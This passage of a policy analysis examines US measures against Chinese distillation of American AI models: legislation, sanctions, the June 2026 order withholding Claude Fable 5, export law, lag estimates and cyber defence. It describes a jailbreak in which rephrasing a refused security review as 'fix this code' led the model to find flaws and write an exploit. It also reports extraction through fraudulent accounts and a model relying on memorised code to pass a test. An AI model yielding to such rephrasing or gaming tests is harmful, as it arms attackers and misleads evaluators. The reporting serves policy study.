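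The remaining danger is to lawful distillation. Critics quoted by 何 complain that H.R. 8283 depends too much on breaches of terms of service, which companies write and can change at any time. A provider could forbid a new use of its answers and have grounds for a federal complaint the next day. The critics want the bill to cover only cases that combine deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction of a model's capabilities, and to explicitly protect open models and safety research. CNAS reads the bill as a list of methods of unauthorised access, which sounds narrower. Whether a breach of terms alone counts as one of those methods would matter greatly to an ordinary research group.

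In testimony in May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies went further, recommending that Congress make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in violation of its terms. The law would then cover the second act, training, as well as the first. But it would also let private companies decide what is criminal, and according to Musk, AI companies generally distil one another.

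The two-part test that 何 describes seems the better rule. It would cover most of what Anthropic says happened in the false-account campaigns, but not a student who fine-tunes a small model on answers from her own account. It would probably miss a laboratory that buys transcripts without asking how they were obtained, unless Congress added a rule against knowingly buying data obtained by fraud.

### Warnings without penalties

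American officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 that some collection of American models' output could amount to intellectual-property theft, The Straits Times reports. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice. According to an American official, it said it was open to acting in cases of such theft but made no concrete commitments.

Bessent used the same test publicly on 23 July, writing that when covert, industrial-scale distillation crosses the line into such theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Both governments thus made action depend on a category that, if Sokhansanj is right, hardly covers distillation. In that case, the Chinese offer committed Beijing to little. Washington would have a stronger position if it complained about false identities and stolen accounts, which are easier to prove and which Beijing can't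 defend as a standard technique.

The warnings may have had some effect. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. Companies that expected no consequences would have little reason to ask. But Anthropic's figures show Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot collecting on an enormous scale between May and July, after Kratsios had promised to hold offenders accountable. The figures end too early to show whether any company changed its behaviour after Bessent's warning.

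The US government has passed up at least one chance to act. In 2025, the committee of agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The Commerce Department then delayed the listings to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). As of June 2026, it had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Officials hesitated even though the case against DeepSeek went beyond distillation and included support for the Chinese military and attempts to obtain restricted chips. H.R. 8283 would require the committee to make a decision, but DeepSeek's listing stalled after the committee had already approved it.

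In mid-November, Hansen was still calling for Entity List penalties against the laboratories implicated in distillation. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, and in its account of the meeting China promised more cooperation on AI. According to AsiaOne, Bessent's main news about AI was an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models. AsiaOne's report mentions no agreement on distillation.

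Four days after the summit, the Commerce Department blacklisted Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. Alibaba is the alleged source of the largest extraction campaign, but BIS cited a different concern, the risk that Apex and six other companies would divert advanced computing hardware to unauthorised users. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

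The Apex listing shows that the trade truce between Trump and Xi doesn't rule out action against a major Chinese company's subsidiary. It also shows that officials were ready to bring a case over chip exports, since the rules on those are far clearer than any rule on learning from a model's answers. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and the truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Until then, a listing for distillation would put at risk a truce that both presidents have spent the year protecting.

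## Withholding the model from foreign users

Filters, identity checks and sanctions all leave a model on sale, so a rival who evades them can still collect its answers. The developer can prevent this by not serving the model at all. A US government order to keep foreigners away from Anthropic's two newest models had this effect for almost three weeks in June 2026. The government was reportedly worried about cyberattacks, not distillation, so the episode is better evidence of the downsides of withholding a model than of how far it sets rivals back.

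### The June order

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong filters against dangerous cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected institutions use Anthropic's strongest models to find weaknesses in their software.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of the researchers' report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on the evening of Friday 12 June, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened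 civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

These rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States. The order covered a company in Paris, a French engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco, and many of Anthropic's researchers. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, the company shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

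Checking users at login wouldn't have been enough anyway. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that businesses build models into their own tools, which send requests automatically. A foreign employee could use Fable through an American company's software without opening an Anthropic account. Login checks miss people who use transfer stations for the same reason.

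The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, describes the method. The researchers gave Fable code containing known and deliberately planted flaws. When it refused to review the code for security problems, they asked it to "fix this code" instead.

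Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. It says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is correct, the order kept foreigners from using Fable for something a Chinese model could already do.

On 26 June, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American institutions, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports. He had evaluated the "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and he exempted foreign employees of the institutions and of Anthropic. His letter didn't mention Fable. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, but only for users the government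 had approved.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

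### What it did to distillation

Claims that the order would slow Chinese developers were conjecture. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought export controls and Anthropic's "anti-distillation" features could make it harder for Chinese open models to catch up, according to *Anthropic Races To Defuse Trump's Fable 5 U.S. Export Curbs* (2026). In *Investor and Informant*, the newsletter writer aicentral argued that losing Claude's answers would hurt Chinese laboratories' training in the long term but help them win customers immediately.

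Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made a stronger prediction, about the filters Anthropic had built into Fable rather than the government's order. He said Chinese developers "might find it nearly impossible now" to use Anthropic's latest model to speed up their own work (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*). His prediction has held up only partly. Zhipu turned to an older Claude model when Anthropic strengthened Fable's protections, but the American agencies say that Moonshot used Fable to develop Kimi K3.

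Temporarily withdrawing a model can delay extraction by at most roughly the length of the withdrawal. A laboratory that wanted a million answers from Fable could start again on 1 July with the same prompts. It could also keep the answers it had collected before the order. At Alibaba's peak rate, a laboratory could have collected almost 9 million exchanges in three days. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and every other American model stayed on sale during the withdrawal.

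Anthropic may have the records to measure the effect, but its published count for Alibaba is a single total for May to July, which doesn't separate out the weeks without Fable. If extractors' traffic fell when Fable disappeared and recovered in July, that would suggest they needed the newest model, whereas sending the same prompts to Opus 4.8 would suggest the older model served them nearly as well.

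### Is an answer an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without first publishing a rule. He cited one legal provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that allows a licence requirement when a controlled item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

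Lawyers at Mayer Brown think the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but the lawyers know of no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreign person worldwide (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Mondaq).

Both provisions also assume that giving someone access to a model is an export. But in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department's export bureau, BIS, had advised that using software remotely isn't an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Lutnick's order is consistent with that advice only if a language model differs from other software in a legally relevant way.

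The government could argue that giving a rival access to a model amounts to releasing the model itself, because the rival can use its answers to reproduce its abilities, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. It compares a model's answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, with difficulty, but the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States still exclude object code.

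The comparison with reverse engineering is imperfect. The scale of the extraction campaigns suggests that distillation is worth the effort far more often. But the student model has its own weights, so a rival who distills a model is even further from having the original than one who reconstructs a program.

Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which particular answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary for, say, building equipment for cyberattacks. That could justify making Anthropic block those answers. To justify blocking all answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do this.

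Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. BIS has since claimed wider powers over remote access in its November rule on advanced chips. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act as a way to get such powers, but Congress still hasn't passed it. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the legal basis for parts of the rule is also unclear. The rule concerns access to computing power and doesn't cover a model's answers.

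### The earlier rule on weights

Export law suits a model's weights much better than its answers, because whoever receives the weights has the technology itself. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export the weights of closed models, whose developers hadn't published the weights, if training had taken more than $10^{26}$ computational operations.

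A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter for each token of text. For DeepSeek's V3, this gives

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

The threshold was therefore about 30 times the computation used to train V3. The rule was meant to cover the largest American models, not everything a rival might find useful.

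The goal was to keep advanced models from malicious actors while letting trustworthy foreign users have them, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025). BIS also applied the control to certain weights produced abroad with American technology. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes a warning to American cloud companies about training an advanced model for a foreign company's American subsidiary and then handing over the weights.

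None of this would have stopped extraction, because Anthropic could have kept selling Claude's answers abroad without a licence. The rule covered transfers of the whole model, whereas the June order was meant to control its use.

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Trump administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation". BIS didn't formally rescind it until the November 2026 chip rule, five months after the same administration imposed a much broader restriction on Anthropic.

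### Serving only some people

A developer can also serve a model only to customers it has vetted. Anthropic announced Mythos in April but kept it from general release, and institutions in about 15 countries eventually got access through Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners approved by the government. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold) reports that OpenAI did so at the White House's request and said that this shouldn't become the "long-term default".

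Vetting makes extraction much harder. If the developer serves only a hundred named institutions, an operator can't open thousands of false accounts and would have to recruit an employee at one of the institutions or break into its systems. The developer still has to choose its partners carefully. Semafor reports that American officials worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

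Developers can also withhold particular abilities instead of the whole model. OpenAI said in September that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Fable and Mythos are two versions of one model, divided in a similar way. Withholding abilities may keep the most dangerous skills from hackers, but a rival that wants to improve its own model's reasoning or ordinary programming can still collect answers from the public version.

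| Measure | What it withholds | What a rival could still learn from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Weights of the largest closed models | All answers sold through an API |
| June order, as Anthropic applied it | All use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Older and competing models |
| Vetted partners only | Use by everyone else | Older and competing models, and anything partners leak |
| Public version with restricted features | Answers on certain subjects | The public version's other answers |

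### What withholding costs

A developer can't earn back the cost of training a model that it isn't allowed to sell. The June order came weeks after Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing, with a valuation above $900 billion. Gordon reports that Fable cost $50 per million tokens of output, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48. Customers who pay about 14 times as much want a better model, so a developer that can't sell its best one has a harder time justifying the higher price. Anthropic hasn't said how much revenue it lost.

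Some of its own staff also lost access to the models. Rozenshtein notes that an order like this could lock out the researchers needed to fix the problem that prompted it. He worries that longer restrictions would make it very hard for American companies to recruit foreign talent. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, government officials had already suggested keeping foreign employees away from frontier models, but the industry persuaded them to leave this out of an executive order.

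American allies learned that Washington could switch off a tool they depended on, without warning or explanation. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, cited the episode before the G7 summit as a warning about relying on American technology, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Gordon that until Washington clarified its criteria, companies and governments would explore alternatives, including European, Canadian and Chinese models.

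Chinese developers saw an opportunity in the order. Zhipu released a new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as something nobody could suddenly take away. Zhipu's shares rose by more than 30% the following Monday. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research predicted that the order would "push scale for Chinese open-source models".

The early evidence for this shift is weaker than it looks. Investors were reacting to Zhipu's new model as well as to Anthropic's troubles. Gordon also reports that Chinese companies made the four most-used models on OpenRouter the previous week, but the order didn't arrive until Friday evening of that week, so it can't explain most of that demand. At most, the order strengthened a trend that low prices had already started.

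If customers do switch to Chinese models, containment could become harder. Kevin Xu attributes extraction partly to a shortage of good data at independent Chinese laboratories. New customers would bring these laboratories money, and those who use a laboratory's own service would also give it real questions to train on. Withholding an American model might therefore help a rival replace some of the data it can no longer extract. Businesses that download the weights and run the model themselves would contribute much less.

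A final drawback of withholding a model is that outsiders can't examine it. Anthropic and the government disagreed in public about how dangerous Fable's jailbreak was, but independent researchers couldn't test the model once it was unavailable. Anthropic's invitation to submit jailbreaks applied only once Fable became available again. Anthropic gave Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert, the research paper at the centre of the dispute, and she concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity". Her assessment is useful, but her access to the paper depended on Anthropic.

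Longer secrecy would be a bigger problem, because a company could use a private model to speed up its own research or find weaknesses in other people's software while the public debated the less capable version on sale. Anthropic has promised the government expanded early access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff to help government evaluators. This would reduce the danger of a capability that only its developer knows about, but it wouldn't help university researchers, foreign governments or customers check the official conclusions.

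### A shorter and narrower restriction

Supporters of withholding models can reply that most of these costs came from how broad and sudden the June order was. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the argument for acting fast, in which the government stops the possible export first and settles the technical dispute afterwards. If that takes two weeks, customers lose little, and a real threat would have had no time to spread.

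Limiting the order to China and a few other countries would have spared Canadian customers and French engineers, but the ban on Chinese users would only have duplicated an Anthropic rule that the extractors were already breaking. To keep out people who lie about who they are, a developer has to serve only people it has checked, which again restricts users in every country.

A short period of vetted access at launch is a better compromise. Trump's executive order of 2 June already created a voluntary version, in which developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to trusted partners. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so developers and customers know in advance which models might face controls. Homeland Security News Wire recommends vetting foreign employees according to the risk of their work rather than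 excluding them all.

Keeping the restriction short reduces lost sales but does less to preserve foreign customers' trust. A hospital or ministry choosing software for the next five years will care that Washington can cut off its access, and Lutnick kept the power to do so again. Published criteria and a fair chance to object would probably reassure such customers more than a promise to keep any restriction short.

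A short restriction delays rivals only briefly, unless the developer uses the time to make the model harder to exploit before everyone gets it. In June, Anthropic used the interruption to train a filter against Amazon's jailbreak. The equivalent against distillation would be to limit a new model to vetted partners until its protections for hidden reasoning were ready. Anthropic didn't announce its strongest protections of that kind until October, more than three months after Fable went back on sale.

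## How long containment delays a rival, and what the delay is worth

If filters, sanctions and vetted launches slow Chinese developers down, those developers should take longer to match each new frontier capability. Most published estimates of this lag cover open-weight models, because anyone can test them and the strongest ones come from Chinese companies accused of extraction.

### How far behind the followers are

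yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, sets out a simple way to calculate the lag. Take an open model released on date $D$ with a score of $S$, and let $T$ be the first date on which any closed model scored at least $S$. Then

$$\text{lag} = D - T$$

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were three months behind on average, or about 7 points. In May 2026, it put the average gap since January at four months, or 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

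Small errors in a score can change the estimated lag by months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. But if Kimi's true score was two points lower, which is well within Epoch AI's margin of error, it had only caught up with GPT-5, which was more than eight months old. Averaging over several models helps, but the change in the lag from three months to four could still be noise.

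The calculation also measures the lag behind models that rivals have already matched. By yaroslavvb's count, when Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came out in June, it matched a version of GPT from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 was already nine points ahead of both on the same index, and the 3.4-month figure doesn't show how long Zhipu would need to match Fable.

Open models lag further behind on cyber tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first figures on this lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got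 only as far on that test as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

The American testing centre, CAISI, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, from the previous December. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimates the lag at 5.7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of cyber tests.

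| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
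| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The cyber rows can't be read as a trend because each organisation uses different tests. Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro lags depend heavily on the tests used. AISI put it five months behind on short cyber tasks. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI put it eight months behind across five subjects and concluded that China was losing ground, while another index showed a fairly steady gap. DeepSeek claimed the model roughly matched others that were only weeks old.

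Public tests probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and those hosts may run the models badly.

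A gap in scores may not correspond to a gap in time. In early October, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind on the LiveBench test, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Less than two months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the top American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the top Chinese model scored 47. In between, the index had changed its method and stronger American models had come out.

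The public lag also leaves out the time a model spends inside its developer before release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds a personal estimate of about two months to the American lead to account for this. Those months matter to a government that wants to know who is ahead, but they matter less for extraction because a rival can't query an unreleased model.

All the models in the table came out before the stronger safeguards of October 2026, so the figures show the lag when extraction was relatively easy. They provide a baseline for later measurements.

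### The first reports of delay

The first evidence that safeguards have slowed anyone came from Reuters on 26 November, in a report carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two unnamed people confirmed that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but hadn't done so. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and thought new American limits on computing could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

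The causal claim rests on a single unnamed source, which is weak evidence, and a model with about 3 trillion parameters could be delayed for many other reasons. Zhipu didn't respond to Reuters. Still, the account is plausible because OpenAI and Anthropic announced their improved protections in the weeks before the planned release.

Moonshot's much larger delay is a forecast and mostly concerns chips. The company expects the usual six months between major releases to grow to twelve or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. Boursorama's *Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*, a French translation of the Reuters story, reports that Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. On that schedule, K4 would be due around January 2027, but one source now expects it around the middle of that year.

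A second person told Reuters that safeguards had already slowed Moonshot too. As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to extract from, the company began collecting answers instead from Google's and Meta's latest models, which had become good enough to be useful. If that is right, the safeguards delayed Moonshot somewhat but also shifted its extraction to other providers. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance, which it credits to changes in the model's design.

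The computing limits come from a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies can't freely import Nvidia's best chips, so some rent them in other countries. The rule requires a licence to supply Chinese companies with computing from data centres outside the United States that hold more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. It also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

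The rule itself probably did not cause Zhipu to miss its November date, because data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). But suppliers and customers may have cut back before the deadline. Moonshot reportedly cancelled a $150 million contract for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware attributes Zhipu's delay to reduced access to chips, but the Reuters source attributed part of the existing delay to safeguards and said access to chips could cause a further one.

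From now on, it will be hard to tell whether safeguards or chip controls caused a lag, so supporters of either can claim credit for it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two should affect different releases. He expects blocked extraction to slow post-training first, and therefore the smaller updates between flagships. He expects limits on computing to delay mainly the large pre-training runs that flagships need. Zhipu's case doesn't fit this neatly, because the delayed model is a flagship and the source partly blames safeguards.

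Comparing companies might help separate the effect of the rule from that of safeguards. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips. Suppose, for illustration, that the lag grows by five months for the first pair and by two for the second. The extra three months would then look like the effect of the rule, and safeguards could account for at most the two months common to both pairs. But this works only if the companies depended equally on extraction, and by Anthropic's count Alibaba collected far more than anyone else.

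The two measures also reinforce each other. A company that loses access to Claude has to use its own computing to produce more of its training text, just as the rule makes computing scarcer. Some of the delay therefore can't be attributed to either measure alone.

Three days before the Reuters report, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, an improved version of an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If outside tests confirm this, the company has made up for some of the computing it lacks with better engineering, and customers have lost less than one would expect from the missing flagship. That result would be weaker evidence of how well Zhipu can replace extracted data, because GLM-5.4 could have learned from answers the company stored months ago.

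### The easiest route sets the lag

A safeguard can work well against most companies and still add little to the lag. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese laboratories can reproduce a new ability in 4 months through distillation or in 9 months through their own research. They would choose distillation, so the lag would be 4 months.

American developers then improve their safeguards, and distillation takes 8 months. But one laboratory finds a way through in 5 months and publishes its model's weights, and the others need only 1 more month to learn from that model. For them, the lag is

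$$\min(8,\; 9,\; 5+1) = 6 \text{ months}$$

The safeguards doubled the time that distillation takes and added only two months to the lag. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Lag for the other laboratories |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 4 months |
| Safeguards hold against everyone | 8 months |
| One laboratory gets through in 5 months and publishes its weights | 6 months |
| The same laboratory waits two weeks before publishing | 6.5 months |
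| The same laboratory never publishes and blocks copying | 8 months |
| Distillation becomes impossible for everyone | 9 months |

Even perfect safeguards can't produce a lag of more than 9 months here, because research then becomes the easiest route.

A provider that wants to prevent second-hand copying has to stop all six of the companies that the American agencies accused in September. If each had an independent 30% chance of defeating a new safeguard, the chance that at least one would succeed would be $1 - 0.7^6$, or about 88%. With a 10% chance each, it would still be about 47%.

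Chinese companies partly control the publishing step. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while it tested its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Alibaba has kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed. If Beijing decided to keep China's best models private, that might slow second-hand diffusion more than any American filter, though a rival could still try to distil a closed Chinese model through its API.

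Abilities can also spread through published training data. Nvidia's Nemotron models, which learned largely from Chinese open models, are among the very few whose post-training data is public, according to Interconnects. A developer could therefore train on text derived from an American model's answers without querying the American model or the Chinese one.

The example treats each route as a complete alternative, but real laboratories mix them. A laboratory that gets half the data it wants might fill in the rest by research and finish sooner than by either route alone. Copying from an open model in a month would also transfer only part of what that model can do. Both simplifications affect the numbers more than they affect the conclusion that the weakest point matters most.

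According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is closer to seven months, and IFP attributes about 6.5 months of catching up to distillation.

If a lead grows by the same amount each time the computing advantage doubles, then 16-fold, which is four doublings, gives 3.25 months per doubling. Recovering 6.5 months is therefore like having four times as much computing. With $k$ for the number of times by which distillation multiplies a follower's computing, the remaining lead is

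$$13 \times \frac{\ln(16/k)}{\ln 16} \text{ months}$$

When $k$ is 4, this gives a lead of 6.5 months. If safeguards reduced $k$ to 2, the lead would grow to about 9.75 months. If distillation ended and nothing replaced it, the lead would return to the full 13 months.

IFP's estimate relies on scarce evidence, including student models distilled from DeepSeek R1, and other Chinese strengths may explain some of the months it counts. ChinaTalk suspects that following closely behind is worth slightly more than 6.5 months in total, because followers save money in other ways too. For example, a lab that waits a few months can sometimes buy the same training exercises for much less than the leader paid.

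A lower estimate comes from inside China, though only at third hand. DeepSeek's researchers calculated that their lag, now three to six months, could grow to nine if they lost distillation completely, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Losing distillation would therefore set DeepSeek back by another three to six months. Tom's Hardware traces the DeepSeek story to The Information, an American news site. Both estimates suggest that even completely successful containment would gain the United States months rather than years.

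### What a few months are worth in cyber defence

AISI values the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare, an argument much like Helen Toner's for an adaptation buffer. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is the clearest case of a developer using that time. It received early access to Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in the browser in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla even claims in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), it credits both the stronger models and its own better methods of directing them, so another company with the same access might find fewer bugs.

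The Chinese models followed within months. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The difference could easily be chance. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the lag on this test was about four months, shorter than Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months for the same model.

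One browser component is a narrow basis for comparison, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about open models. Memorized code may also inflate some cyber scores. In another test, the security company Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so any discount should apply to their scores as well as the Chinese model's.

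The way Zhipu gained these abilities is also a problem for containment. Anthropic accuses the company of extracting hacking skills from American models, but Axios reports that Zhipu also trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, which no filter on Claude can prevent. ChinaTalk says that even a provider that hides a model's reasoning has to show customers the commands the model runs on their computers. A rival can record those commands, test whether the resulting code works, and train on the successes. Writing exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws) is a form of programming, so this skill, which worries defenders most, is among the hardest to hide.

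A software fix protects users only once they install it. Until then, attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it turned 8 of them into working exploits. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without seeing the source code. By late October, Epoch AI had shown that GLM-5.3 could do similar work. It turned Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into one-click exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

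Installation therefore limits how much a longer lag can help. In jyn, in *a year to fix security*, a programmer's blog post, deploying the fixes is the hard part that remains once AI can find and repair the flaws. Suppose that a fix is ready one month after a frontier model finds the flaw, and that organisations install it at a steady rate over the following year. When the attackers' model arrives, the protected share is

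$$\frac{\text{lag} - 1}{12}$$

| Lag | Organisations protected |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% |
| 6 months | 42% |
| 9 months | 67% |

In this invented case, raising the lag from 4 to 6 months protects another sixth of the organisations. Further delay would add little for a flaw in a browser that updates itself within weeks, because nearly everyone would already be safe after 4 months. The extra time is worth most to hospitals, factories and water companies that update slowly, if they can get the fixes.

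A longer lag also leaves attackers with a weaker model relative to the frontier. Lyptus Research estimates that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It also estimates the lag at 5.7 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about twice as long as the best open one. If the lag grew to nine months while the pace stayed the same, the ratio would rise to $2^{9/5.7}$, or about three. This gap gives an advantage only to defenders who have access to the closed model.

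### Military use

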